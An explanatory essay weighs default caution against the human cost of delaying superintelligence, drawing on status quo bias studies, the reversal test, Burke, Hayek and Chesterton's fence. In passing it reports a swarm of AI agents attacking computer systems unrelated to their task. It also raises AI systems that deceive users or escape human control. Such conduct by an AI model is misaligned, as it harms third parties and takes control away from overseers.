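# Default caution and the human cost of delay in decisions about transformative technology

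## What do default caution and the cost-of-delay argument each claim?

Default caution and the cost-of-delay argument are rival approaches to deciding about a new technology that is poorly understood and could have very large effects. Default caution is the rule that there should be a presumption against such a technology, which the case for it must overcome. The cost-of-delay argument is the claim that postponing a beneficial technology kills or harms people it would have helped, and that these losses count like any others. People have used both approaches in debates about nuclear power, medical research and house building. In recent years the sharpest dispute has been over artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

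Suppose a company has trained an AI system much more capable than any before it. Its scientists expect the system to speed up medical research. Their tests have found no sign that it would deceive its users or escape their control, but they do not know how to test for everything that worries them. The company can release the system now or delay it for two years to do safety research. The worst case is a catastrophe, which in this debate means an outcome that kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future.

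### The case for waiting

A defender of default caution might reason as follows.

1. An action with large effects will also have large effects that nobody foresees.
2. People have lived through the existing state of affairs, which is some evidence that it is survivable. No such evidence exists for the state of affairs after the change.
3. Where one option has a record of survival and the other has none, those who favour the untried option should have to show that it is safe enough. Their opponents need not show that it is dangerous.
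4. So the company should wait, unless it can show that release is safe enough.

Premise 1 alone gives little reason for caution, since an unforeseen effect could be a cure as easily as a disaster. Premise 2 creates the asymmetry, because the present world has passed a rough test and the world after release has not. The value of that test depends on whether existing conditions will last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) doubts that they will, because he expects powerful technologies other than AI to raise the background level of danger. Premise 3 is a rule about who bears the burden of proof, and no observation could confirm it. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the rule more bluntly, writing that anyone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to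 carry on.

Default caution does not require a high estimate of the danger. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. A director of the company who believes that figure has reason enough to vote to wait, without any presumption in favour of caution. The presumption matters when a director has heard 50 per cent from one expert and a fraction of 1 per cent from another, and trusts neither.

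### The case for releasing now

The opposing argument also starts from something that everyone accepts.

1. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes.
2. The system would prevent some of these deaths, and would start sooner if the company released it sooner.
3. Holding the system back is a decision, just as releasing it is.
4. Deaths that follow from a decision count the same whether the decision was to act or to wait.
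5. So the deaths that two years of waiting would cause count in full against waiting.

At Bostrom's daily rate, about 124 million people die in two years. The number relevant to the decision is smaller, because it includes only the people whom the system would have saved once laboratories, trials and hospitals had turned its findings into treatments. It is easy to believe that some such people exist. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

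Still, premise 2 is a forecast, and the first premise of the case for caution casts doubt on it. If nobody can foresee the large effects of a large action, nobody can be sure of the cures either. Defenders of the cost-of-delay argument can reply that cures are more likely than an arbitrary side effect because the company is aiming at them, and that the deaths they would prevent are already happening. Premise 4 is open to doubt because many moral philosophers think it worse to kill than to let die, and for them a death caused by release weighs more than a death that release would have prevented. At the other extreme, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls deaths from withheld AI "a form of murder". The cost-of-delay argument doesn't depend on that claim, only on the deaths counting morally.

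The conclusion of the cost-of-delay argument is correspondingly modest, because waiting can do real harm and still be the better choice. Amodei feels the urgency of the cures but still wants developers to slow down, because he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The factual premises of the two positions are also compatible, since release may have large effects that nobody foresees, and people may die without it. The remaining dispute is over how large each danger is and what the company should do if it cannot find out.

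### Putting numbers on the choice

Anyone comparing the two options will probably begin with expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a release has a 90 per cent chance of saving 100 people and a 10 per cent chance of killing 200, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70 lives saved. By this measure, the release is exactly as good as saving 70 people for certain. People have long disputed whether the measure still makes sense when nobody recovers from the bad outcome.

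Much of the danger of release comes in one event, while the danger of waiting is spread over time. Comparing them requires the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a death or a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Bostrom compares AI development to a dangerous operation being considered by a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because the player could simply put the gun down. Suppose the patient's hazard without surgery is 1 per cent a month, which comes to 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent, over two years. If today's surgeon loses 10 per cent of patients and a better one, available in two years, will lose 5 per cent, she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if she has the operation now and about a 75 per cent chance if she waits. If her hazard were 0.1 per cent a month, she should wait, since her chance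 would then be almost 93 per cent. Bostrom's own model has the same structure, and in it even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive.

Those sums need probabilities, which can be estimated in two ways. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the particulars of the case, as a firm's chemists do when they are confident in a new drug because they understand how it acts on the disease. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases. An investor does this if she ignores the chemistry, notes that nine in ten comparable drugs have failed and gives this one a 10 per cent chance. The past drugs she uses for comparison are her reference class. A different reference class, such as only drugs for the same disease, might have given her 30 per cent.

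The case for caution about AI can depend on which past technologies AI is compared with. In Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who were certain that they were saving the world but, in Aaronson's view, left it more dependent on fossil fuels. If AI is like nuclear power, that record is a warning against caution. Alexander agrees about nuclear power but argues that he can still judge AI on its specifics. He points out that Osama bin Laden could not have defended a supervirus laboratory by citing how often people have exaggerated the dangers of science. The example shows that a good average record does not remove the need to examine each case, though it does not show that AI resembles the laboratory.

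Finally, the comparison depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, we consider only the welfare of people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, we also consider possible future people, including those whose existence depends on our choice. If a couple could have a happy child, the child's happiness is a reason to have it on the impersonal view. It is not a reason on the person-affecting view, because nobody misses out if they decide against it. In the company's case, a catastrophe would kill the eight billion or so people now alive, and on the impersonal view the loss would also include every life that might have followed. With so many possible lives included, even a slight reduction in the chance of catastrophe can seem to outweigh two years of ordinary deaths.

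### Bias, presumption and value

People who call someone "too attached to the status quo" may mean any of three things, and each calls for a different reply.

Three directors of the company might vote to hold the system back for different reasons. The chairman votes that way because the system is not out yet. If a predecessor had released it last month, he would vote just as firmly to keep it in use, on the same evidence. He shows status quo bias, which means favouring an option because it is the existing state of affairs, when that fact gives no good reason to favour it. This is an error, and psychologists have found it in experiments. The chief engineer votes to wait because she thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to make a large and poorly understood change. This is a presumption that evidence can overcome, and she will change her vote if the tests are good enough. The third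 director, a retired teacher, expects the system to be safe. She votes against it because she values a world in which people make the discoveries and write the books, and she would be sorry to lose that world even to a somewhat better one. Experiments on bias cannot refute this value, but she still has to say how many deaths she would accept to preserve that world.

The three can look identical to an observer, and one person can be moved by all of them. So a critic who finds status quo bias in the population has not yet refuted the engineer. She favours the existing state because people have survived it, which may be a good reason, and the definition of the bias does not settle whether it is. But the engineer cannot rely on the teacher's reasons either. If she still refuses after the tests have met the standard she set, she can no longer appeal to a presumption.

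Enthusiasm for technology can also reflect a bias, a presumption or values. A director who wanted to release the system merely because it is new would be biased. Andreessen presumes in favour of letting people build. He also holds values that do not depend on how many lives technology saves. He praises adventure, ambition and "leaps into the unknown", and counts the advance of technology among the most virtuous things people can do.

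### Who holds which position

The oldest version of default caution is political. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, objected to the French Revolution partly because he thought long-standing institutions contain practical wisdom that no single generation could work out from scratch. Burkean conservatives apply the same caution to almost any sweeping reform, whether or not it involves technology.

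Most advocates of a pause propose something narrower. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowing of AI development or deployment, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because he forecasts that making the risk very small will take many years. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume, as slowly as he could without losing to it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little, and thinks it unlikely that a society which stopped would fail to start again for an extremely long time. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance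 to jump*, expects the opposite, arguing that progress depends on a momentum of investment that a pause would break, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Accelerationists hold, for varying reasons, that AI development should go as fast as possible, or at least faster than it does now. Andreessen appeals to lives saved, economic growth and national strength. He blames the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which regulators restrict activities before anyone has proved them harmful, for holding back nuclear power. Like Burke, he believes that no central authority can know enough to redesign a society, an idea he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Burke's followers conclude that reformers should leave inherited arrangements alone, whereas Andreessen objects to planners interfering with inventors, so ignorance alone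 does not settle which side bears the burden of proof.

The same person may favour caution for one technology and speed for another. Alexander would have built more nuclear plants and would loosen the rules on housing, but he makes an exception for AI because a failure there could destroy everything at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes himself as an accelerationist by nature but now favours a cap on the intelligence of AI systems. In a December 2026 podcast interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in translation as *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he says he regrets this conclusion. He doubts that people would be safe if developers let AI improve itself without limit today.

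Altman's change of mind is part of a wider shift. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace, alarmed that AI was speeding up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause.

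The debate has since shifted to how long to delay and on what terms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic, Amodei's company, delayed training its next frontier model by six weeks. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve later ones. Lifland replied that the slowdown would have to last many years.

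## Is it a mistake to prefer things as they are?

Psychologists and economists have found that many people like an option better when it is already in place. Showing that these people are wrong is harder, because changing course can take time and effort, and whoever chose the existing option may have had a good reason. Some philosophers also think we owe a certain loyalty to valuable things that already exist, even when something slightly better could replace them.

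### The experiments

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reported the first controlled tests, in which the two economists gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, the students chose among four ways to divide a government safety budget between cars and roads. In a neutral version, which didn't identify any of the four as the existing division, 18 per cent of the students gave 70 per cent of the money to cars. That share rose to 52 per cent among students told that this was the existing division, and fell to 16 per cent among those told that the government used one of the others. The groups were small (28 students answered the neutral version), but 46 of the study's 66 options followed the same pattern, being chosen most often when presented as the existing option and least often when presented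 as an alternative to it.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and estimated the size of the advantage. An option that would win a share *n* of the choices in a neutral setting wins about 0.17 + 0.83*n* when it is the existing option and about 0.83*n* when a rival is. Two candidates who would otherwise split the vote evenly would therefore finish at about 59 to 41 in the incumbent's favour. Unpopular options gain the most, since one with a neutral share of 10 per cent rises to about 25 per cent, while one with 80 per cent gains only about three points.

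The same thing happened with quantities. Students playing a water commissioner in a drought gave a town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000.

Real decisions are harder to interpret. In the 1980s, Harvard employees could choose among several health plans, and the university kept adding new ones. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43 per cent of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23 per cent of those who had just joined. Only about 3 per cent of employees switched plans in a typical year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser take the gap as strong evidence of bias, but long-standing members may have wanted to keep their doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that preserved the choice of doctor, 466 employees moved to it from the standard plan within a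 year. They were evidently willing to change plans when they could keep what they liked about the old one.

A study of electricity customers in California has a similar weakness. Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, asked households with a very reliable supply and households with a much less reliable one to rank six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60.2 per cent ranked their own service first and 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's, although it would have cut their rates by 30 per cent. In the less reliable group, 58.3 per cent ranked their own service first and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one at rates 30 per cent higher. Differences in income and electricity use were too small to explain this. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, attribute the pattern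 mainly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. But they concede that people with frequent power cuts may have learned to cope with them, or even to enjoy candlelit dinners.

The questionnaires avoid this difficulty because the students had no history with the options. Their results have also held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then put four of the original questions to Americans recruited online. A first group of 311 people answered two of the questions, and a second group of 316 answered all four. The bias reappeared in the questions about the safety budget, an inherited investment portfolio and a choice of college jobs, though several of the differences for the portfolio were not statistically significant on their own. It was weak or absent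 in the question about the colour of a new car.

The bias appeared in three questions but not in the one about colour. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because people imagine problems with switching in the other three, though their data could not test the idea. They also point out that most people know which colours they like and are less sure about investments. A buyer who wants another colour need only tell the dealer, and he knows exactly what he will get. Somebody who changes jobs may have to move house and make new friends, and may find out too late that they can't stand the new department. The questionnaire doesn't mention these problems, but a sensible reader may imagine them.

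Samuelson and Zeckhauser tried to exclude switching costs, for example by telling readers that taxes and brokers' fees on a change of portfolio would be insignificant. But they admit that a student with little information about the safety budget might reasonably assume that somebody had picked the existing division for a good reason. Xiao and colleagues found the strongest bias in the safety budget decision. Some people who look biased in these studies may therefore have been treating the existing choice as evidence, much as the cautious engineer in the AI company does.

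### Keeping things or doing nothing

In most of these cases, people can keep the existing option by doing nothing, so a preference for inaction would look just like a preference for the status quo. For example, car insurance in Pennsylvania came with a full right to sue unless the driver gave it up for a lower premium, and Xiao and colleagues cite a finding that 75 per cent of drivers kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for the same right, and 20 per cent did. Each group may have been attached to the policy it had, or few people in either state may have bothered to fill in a form.

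Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated the two biases by inventing cases in which keeping things as they are requires action. Frank's investment manager plans to exchange his shares for others unless he objects. He does not object, and the new shares do worse than the old ones. Henry, in the same position, objects and keeps his shares, and then the shares he refused do better. Each man has missed out on $1,200. Most of the 20 people who ranked such stories thought that people like Henry would feel worse, the opposite of what we would expect if change is what people regret.

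In a second experiment, 50 people made a series of choices, such as between two insurance policies. Ritov and Baron varied which policy the person already had and, separately, which one would follow from doing nothing. When switching the option that followed from doing nothing changed a person's choice, 72 per cent of the changes favoured inaction. When switching the existing option changed it, 51 per cent favoured the status quo, about what chance would produce. People did favour the status quo, at 62 per cent, when they had to act whichever option they chose. Ritov and Baron conclude that at least part of what others had called status quo bias is omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from action more severely than the same harm from inaction.

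Vaccination is the best-known example. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, found that people hesitate to vaccinate an imaginary child if the vaccine can kill, even when the disease is much more likely to kill the child. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes the usual version of the experiment, in which the disease kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children and the vaccine kills between 0 and 10 in 10,000. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 doubles the child's risk of death.

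Later work supports the effect but leaves its size uncertain, particularly for decisions. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman successfully repeated a classic experiment, finding that people rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction. FORRT's record of replications, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists 313 participants for the study. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger when people judged morality and blame than when they decided what to do, and there were some signs that journals had published positive results more readily.

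Omission bias could distort judgments about new technology, because people harmed because a drug was never introduced are easy to overlook. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of doctors who take drugs to improve their concentration. People may worry that the drugs will ruin the doctors' sleep and give less thought to the mistakes that a more attentive doctor would avoid. But a preference for inaction does not always favour the world as it is, since doing nothing lets changes already under way continue. In the case of AI, people disagree about which course counts as doing nothing.

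### The reversal test

Experimenters detect bias by comparing groups of people who saw different versions of a question, because one person's answer reveals very little. To tell that the chairman of the AI company is biased, someone would have to know how he would have voted if the system were already in use. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a way to check for bias in a single person.

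Bostrom and Ord use the example of a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Opponents have feared that cleverer people would be more easily bored, would be better at designing weapons, or would oppress everybody else. Bostrom and Ord propose a way to examine such judgments.

1. Someone believes that raising people's intelligence would do more harm than good.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would do more good than harm.
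3. If she says no, she is committed to thinking that today's level is a local optimum, meaning a value from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.
4. Ask her why today's level should be a local optimum. If she has no good answer, there is reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

Their reasoning is easiest to see on a graph. Suppose we plot how well society does against average intelligence, and the line has a few hills. The hilltops are the local optima, and at nearly every other point a step in one direction leads up. It would be a coincidence if humanity were on a hilltop, so anyone who thinks it is should give a reason. If they don't, we have grounds to suspect their view, though not proof that it is wrong.

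People who want a change in the opposite direction don't have to defend the status quo. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. He also seems to think that parents already control their children too much, so Bostrom and Ord allow that he may pass their test. The US President's Council on Bioethics, however, expressed misgivings about much longer lives but said it would not wish for shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord think it should have argued that the present lifespan is about right.

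Such arguments sometimes exist, and Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds. One is based on evolution. The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because natural selection would have weeded out hearts that were much too large or small. We can be less confident that the same is true of intelligence. Larger brains used to be a disadvantage because food was scarce and a big head made birth dangerous, but we now have supermarkets and caesarean sections. Evolution may also have missed improvements that require several mutations at once, and it favours traits that spread our genes, whether or not they make us happy.

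An opponent may instead accept that a different value would be better but object to the expense and disruption of the change. The United States, for example, might be better off with the metric system and still be right not to adopt it. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning against a proposal to make everyone four inches taller, since we would have to alter clothes, cars and buildings for no obvious benefit. They reject it as an argument against raising intelligence. Schools would need new curricula, but they rewrite their curricula anyway, and society would bear the expense and disruption only once, while the benefits would last.

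The argument from risk is closer to default caution. If the possible gain is small and the possible loss is enormous, it may be wise to keep things as they are, even if they could probably be better. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or medicine, so its estimate of the benefits would have been far too low. The example somewhat favours their case, since we know how that change turned out.

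Finally, somebody with a person-affecting view may say that we do nobody a favour by creating cleverer people in place of those who would otherwise have existed. That objection does not apply to enhancing people already alive. Hardly anyone thinks it would be fine for an adult to lower her own intelligence by eating lead paint, so anyone who claims that becoming slightly cleverer would do her no good needs a reason. Existing people could also benefit from a cleverer next generation, which might discover more cures and look after them better in old age.

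### The poisoned water

Because judgments about transition costs and risk can themselves be biased, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In their example, a chemical has got into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage in the whole population, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Most people would say we should use it.

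Many years later, the poison is about to disappear from the water. Suppose the average score on an intelligence test is 100, and the therapy restored five points that the poison took away. When the poison is gone, the average will rise to 105. Almost nobody would say we should add more poison to prevent this. If it is good to let the average rise to 105, Bostrom and Ord argue, it would have been good to raise it to 105 with the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

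The story separates keeping the existing level of intelligence from leaving things alone. At the start, we preserve the existing level by acting. At the end, we can preserve it only by acting again, so a preference for leaving things alone favors letting intelligence rise. Someone who opposed enhancement only out of attachment to the present level should want the poison back. According to Bostrom and Ord, a person who refuses to put it back has already accounted for the difficulties of transition, the risks and everything else, since society would have to adjust to an average of 105 in either case.

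This seems right about new school curricula but less so about risk. By the time the poison disappears, people have lived with the therapy for decades and know that it did not shorten their lives or make them cruel. Nobody knows this when the therapy is new. Bostrom and Ord can assume that their therapy is medically safe, but the safety of a real technology is often in dispute. A cautious person could consistently oppose the first use of an untested therapy and refuse to undo its effects after thirty good years.

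### What the critics dispute

The philosopher Steve Clarke accepts that the reversal test can be useful, but in *The Reversal Test, Status Quo Bias, and Opposition to Human Cognitive Enhancement* (2016) he argues that Bostrom and Ord claim too much for it. He says that they need to state more clearly what burden of proof it imposes, that they overlook one way of meeting that burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. The burden matters when, for example, a nurse is right that a ward runs well with its present number of beds but can't explain why. If her failure to explain is only grounds for suspicion, as Bostrom and Ord mostly say, she should look harder for her reasons. If it shows that she is biased, as they also sometimes imply, the test will wrongly count people as biased when they judge well but can't explain their judgments.

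Bostrom and Ord reason that it would be a coincidence if the present value were the best one, but that also depends on how the value came about. A thermostat is probably set near the temperature the household likes, because people turn it up when they are cold and down when they are hot. Someone therefore has good reason to think that one degree more and one degree less would both be worse. Bostrom and Ord make this point about evolution, but markets, customs and laws can also correct themselves, which may explain the wisdom Burke saw in old institutions. If so, there is some wisdom in the bias too, and a person may be right to trust a custom even without being able to say why it works.

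A defender of the test can reply by asking whether the correction took place. People adjust a thermostat within minutes of feeling cold, but they may not notice for a century that a law has made them poorer. The people who correct a custom also don't always include those it harms. So the case for trusting the existing state is strongest where mistakes show up quickly and someone can fix them, and it gives little support to a value that nobody ever chose or adjusted.

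Another objection to the test, from the philosopher of technology Alfred Nordmann, is that we cannot optimise human traits one at a time and without regard to their history. A better memory, for instance, might make it harder to forgive. Bostrom and Ord can answer that we should then judge the whole package of changes, but a package has no obvious opposite. We know what it would mean to reverse a rise in intelligence, but it is less clear how to reverse a proposal that makes people cleverer, less forgiving and more dependent on doctors.

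Christian Weidemann thinks the double reversal test confuses the issue. In many debates about enhancement, the practical question is whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of the transition, and he doubts that a story about poison helps to answer it. His criticism is fair up to a point. The story can show a person that she likes the outcome more than she thought, but not whether the outcome justifies the transition.

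### Loyalty to what exists

A more radical reply to Bostrom and Ord is that preferring the existing state can be rational even when a better one is available. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for this in his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. Suppose a museum could dissolve an old painting and use the materials to make a slightly better one. The museum should do so if all that matters is the total amount of value in the world, but Cohen thinks we value the painting itself, not merely the beauty it contains. He allows that a large enough improvement can justify the loss, and he sees no reason to preserve an injustice just because it exists.

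In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo is sometimes fully rational, because we have reason to favour valuable things that already exist. Economists and philosophers often assume that such a preference must be irrational. Nebel's view would explain some ordinary moral convictions. For example, parents would not exchange their child for a slightly happier one, and we don't think them biased for it.

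One objection is that this makes the right choice depend on an accident of timing, since Cohen would have the museum keep the finer painting if it had bought that one first. A conservative can reply that the two situations differ, because in one of them the museum has to destroy something precious to improve its collection. That seems a fair answer for paintings and children. But it leaves open how much better a replacement must be before we should give up the original, and without such a limit the view could excuse almost any refusal to change.

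Conservatism about value helps the retired teacher on the company's board, but it does not always favour waiting. The patients whom a new drug would save also have value and already exist, and on Cohen's view, having more children cannot make up for their deaths. The view also applies poorly to numbers. A person can love a painting or a way of life, but it is hard to see how anyone could owe loyalty to an average intelligence of 100 or a particular speed of technical progress.

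### Today's pace of AI

The pace of AI development can be a little faster or a little slower, so the reversal test applies to it. Lifland wants AI to go more slowly and Andreessen wants it to go faster, so the test isn't a problem for either of them. But someone who thinks that both faster and slower development would make things worse needs a reason to think that today's pace is the best.

Someone who prefers the current pace of development cannot easily say that society has adjusted it until it was right. The pace depends mostly on competition between companies, the supply of chips and investors' willingness to pay for them. None of these responds much to the number of patients waiting for a cure or to the chance of a catastrophe, so it would be surprising if together they had produced the pace that best balances those two concerns.

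Someone who prefers the current pace of AI development may have a better argument in transition costs. Governments might need years to negotiate a slowdown and check that others were keeping to it, while speeding AI up would require public money and new power stations. These are good reasons to accept a pace that is slightly wrong. They are less persuasive if the pace is badly wrong, and anyone who thinks millions of lives depend on the pace must fear that it is.

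Someone who defends today's pace of AI development may also argue that going faster would leave less time for safety research, while going slower would let China catch up. Both dangers may be real, but either change would also have benefits. To make her case, she has to show that the costs of speeding up outweigh the benefits, and that the same is true of slowing down. If she can't, she should suspect that she favours today's pace because she is used to it. If AI is accelerating, she should also say whether she wants to keep the present speed or the present acceleration, since either could count as keeping things as they are.

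The double reversal test can also be applied to the pace of AI. Suppose a chip shortage is about to slow AI progress by a fifth, and governments can set up a research fund that exactly makes up for it. Someone who approves of the fund must then decide what should happen to it when the shortage ends. Keeping it would make progress faster than it is today, so if she would keep it, she apparently thinks faster is better. But she can also say that governments should close it. That answer isn't absurd, because closing a fund is an ordinary thing to do, unlike poisoning the water supply in the intelligence case. The test is therefore much less likely to change anyone's mind about the pace of AI than about intelligence. A sceptic about AI could also reverse the example, starting with a discovery that threatens to speed up progress and a tax that holds it back.

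All of this concerns small changes, but much of the debate about AI concerns very large ones. Bostrom and Ord grant in a footnote that the reversal test tends to be less decisive when the change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. A woman who eats 2,400 calories a day can sensibly refuse to eat either 1,200 or 4,800. She only has to believe that the best amount for her lies somewhere between those extremes, even if it isn't exactly 2,400. If she insisted that 2,350 and 2,450 were both worse, she would need to explain why.

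An advocate of change might try to avoid this by dividing a large step into small ones. Bostrom and Ord describe a series of poisonings, each followed by another round of therapy, that leaves people far more intelligent than they are now. They ask at which point anyone should have objected. The method works if each step has small effects and people can stop when they dislike the result. With AI, it may fail at the step that matters most, because a system only slightly more capable than the last might be the first that can escape human control. So a person can reject both a permanent halt and a race to superintelligence without proving that today's pace is exactly right.

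## Why should ignorance of side effects count against acting?

Unknown side effects do not by themselves count against a large change, though someone who rejects both a race to superintelligence and a permanent halt may still feel that they do. Suppose the AI company's scientists can estimate the main benefit of releasing their system but know nothing about its hundred side effects. If each side effect is as likely to save a thousand people as to kill a thousand, the expected total of the side effects is zero, and the expected value of release equals the benefit the scientists estimated. Their ignorance widens the range of possible outcomes but does not lower the average.

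In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton warned against confusing unforeseen consequences with undesirable ones. He gave five reasons why people fail to foresee what their actions will do. They may lack knowledge, or they may make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they don't look beyond it. Their values may require the action regardless of its consequences. And a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes, as when Marx's forecast that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to organise, which helped to prove him wrong.

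Among the causes of overlooked side effects, wanting the result too badly is the only one that gives much reason to expect bad surprises. A firm with a drug to sell will search harder for extra benefits than for harms, so the effects it misses will probably include more harms than benefits. But the drug's opponents will search harder for harms, and a regulator who has listened to both sides has no obvious reason to think the remaining surprises will be bad. A defender of default caution therefore needs another reason to expect bad surprises, or to think that people overestimate the benefits they foresee.

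### Knowledge that nobody can state

Burke's trust in old institutions gives one reason to expect bad surprises. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he wrote that each person's stock of reason is small, and people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He wanted "infinite caution" from anyone about to pull down a structure that had served society tolerably well for centuries. But he accepted some change, because he thought a state with no means of changing could not preserve itself.

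Hayek explained how an institution could contain knowledge that none of its members has. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he described habits, tools and institutions as adaptations to past experience, which last because less suitable ones die out. For example, ten villages might bury their waste in different places for different religious reasons. Those that bury it uphill from the well lose more children, and over the generations they shrink or copy their neighbours, until nearly everyone buries waste downhill. The priests explain the custom with a story about a river god, and nobody knows that it prevents disease. A reformer who realises the story is false and moves the pit uphill will make people ill.

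Selection has already removed many of an old custom's harmful side effects, but nothing has yet removed those of a reformer's plan. Default caution can therefore count ignorance of side effects more heavily against adopting the plan than against keeping the custom.

People often cite Chesterton's fence for the same idea, although the reasoning is different. Patheos' *Chesterton's fence* reprints the passage, which comes from a 1929 book by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to "go away and think" and to come back when he does see the use of it. Somebody built the fence, so a follower of Chesterton has to research its purpose, can hope to find it, and may then decide to remove the fence. The villagers' custom had no designer to ask, so a follower of Hayek may have to respect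 it without ever learning the reason for it.

The reason for an institution is especially hard to find when the institution prevents something. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *The problem with Chesterton's fence*, one reader notes that good locks make a house look as if it never needed them. Jason Crawford argues in *Chesterton's Missing Fence* that people who want to bring back an old institution should likewise first find out why an earlier generation got rid of it.

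A common reply is that institutions also survive through power or luck. Slavery and hereditary aristocracy lasted for centuries, and the interests of slave owners and aristocrats are enough to explain this without hidden wisdom. Selection can also preserve a useless custom by accident. A village could outlast its neighbours because it had better spears, and its burial customs would then spread too, whether or not they kept anyone healthy.

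Armstrong uses Chesterton's rule to argue against applying it. Modern democracies with market economies routinely remove old institutions without fully understanding them, and he thinks this habit is now an established institution with a decent record. By Chesterton's rule, we shouldn't interfere with the habit until we understand it. Armstrong's best example is Britain's National Health Service, which basically worked even though most predictions about it, hopeful and gloomy, were badly wrong. He admits that he has judged the record only informally, and another reader objects that reformers argued about most of his examples for years before acting.

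Hayek did not think his argument supported leaving things alone. In "Why I Am Not a Conservative", the postscript to *The Constitution of Liberty*, he criticised conservatives for fearing change whose outcome they cannot predict. Selection needs variety, and if all ten villages had dug their pits uphill, no villager would have had a healthier neighbour to copy. Hayek was arguing against planners who impose one scheme on everybody. Adam Smith had already mocked this kind of planner as the "man of system", who moves people like chess pieces, and Vital City's *It's Hard to Change People* traces the idea from Smith to Hayek.

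With AI, it is unclear who the planner is. A government that bans a technology everywhere imposes one scheme on everybody, which is why Andreessen can cite Hayek in his support. But a company that releases a system able to transform every country at once does much the same, because it leaves no unaffected place for comparison. Hayek's argument supports running many separate experiments much more than running a single very large one.

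### Disturbing a system that works

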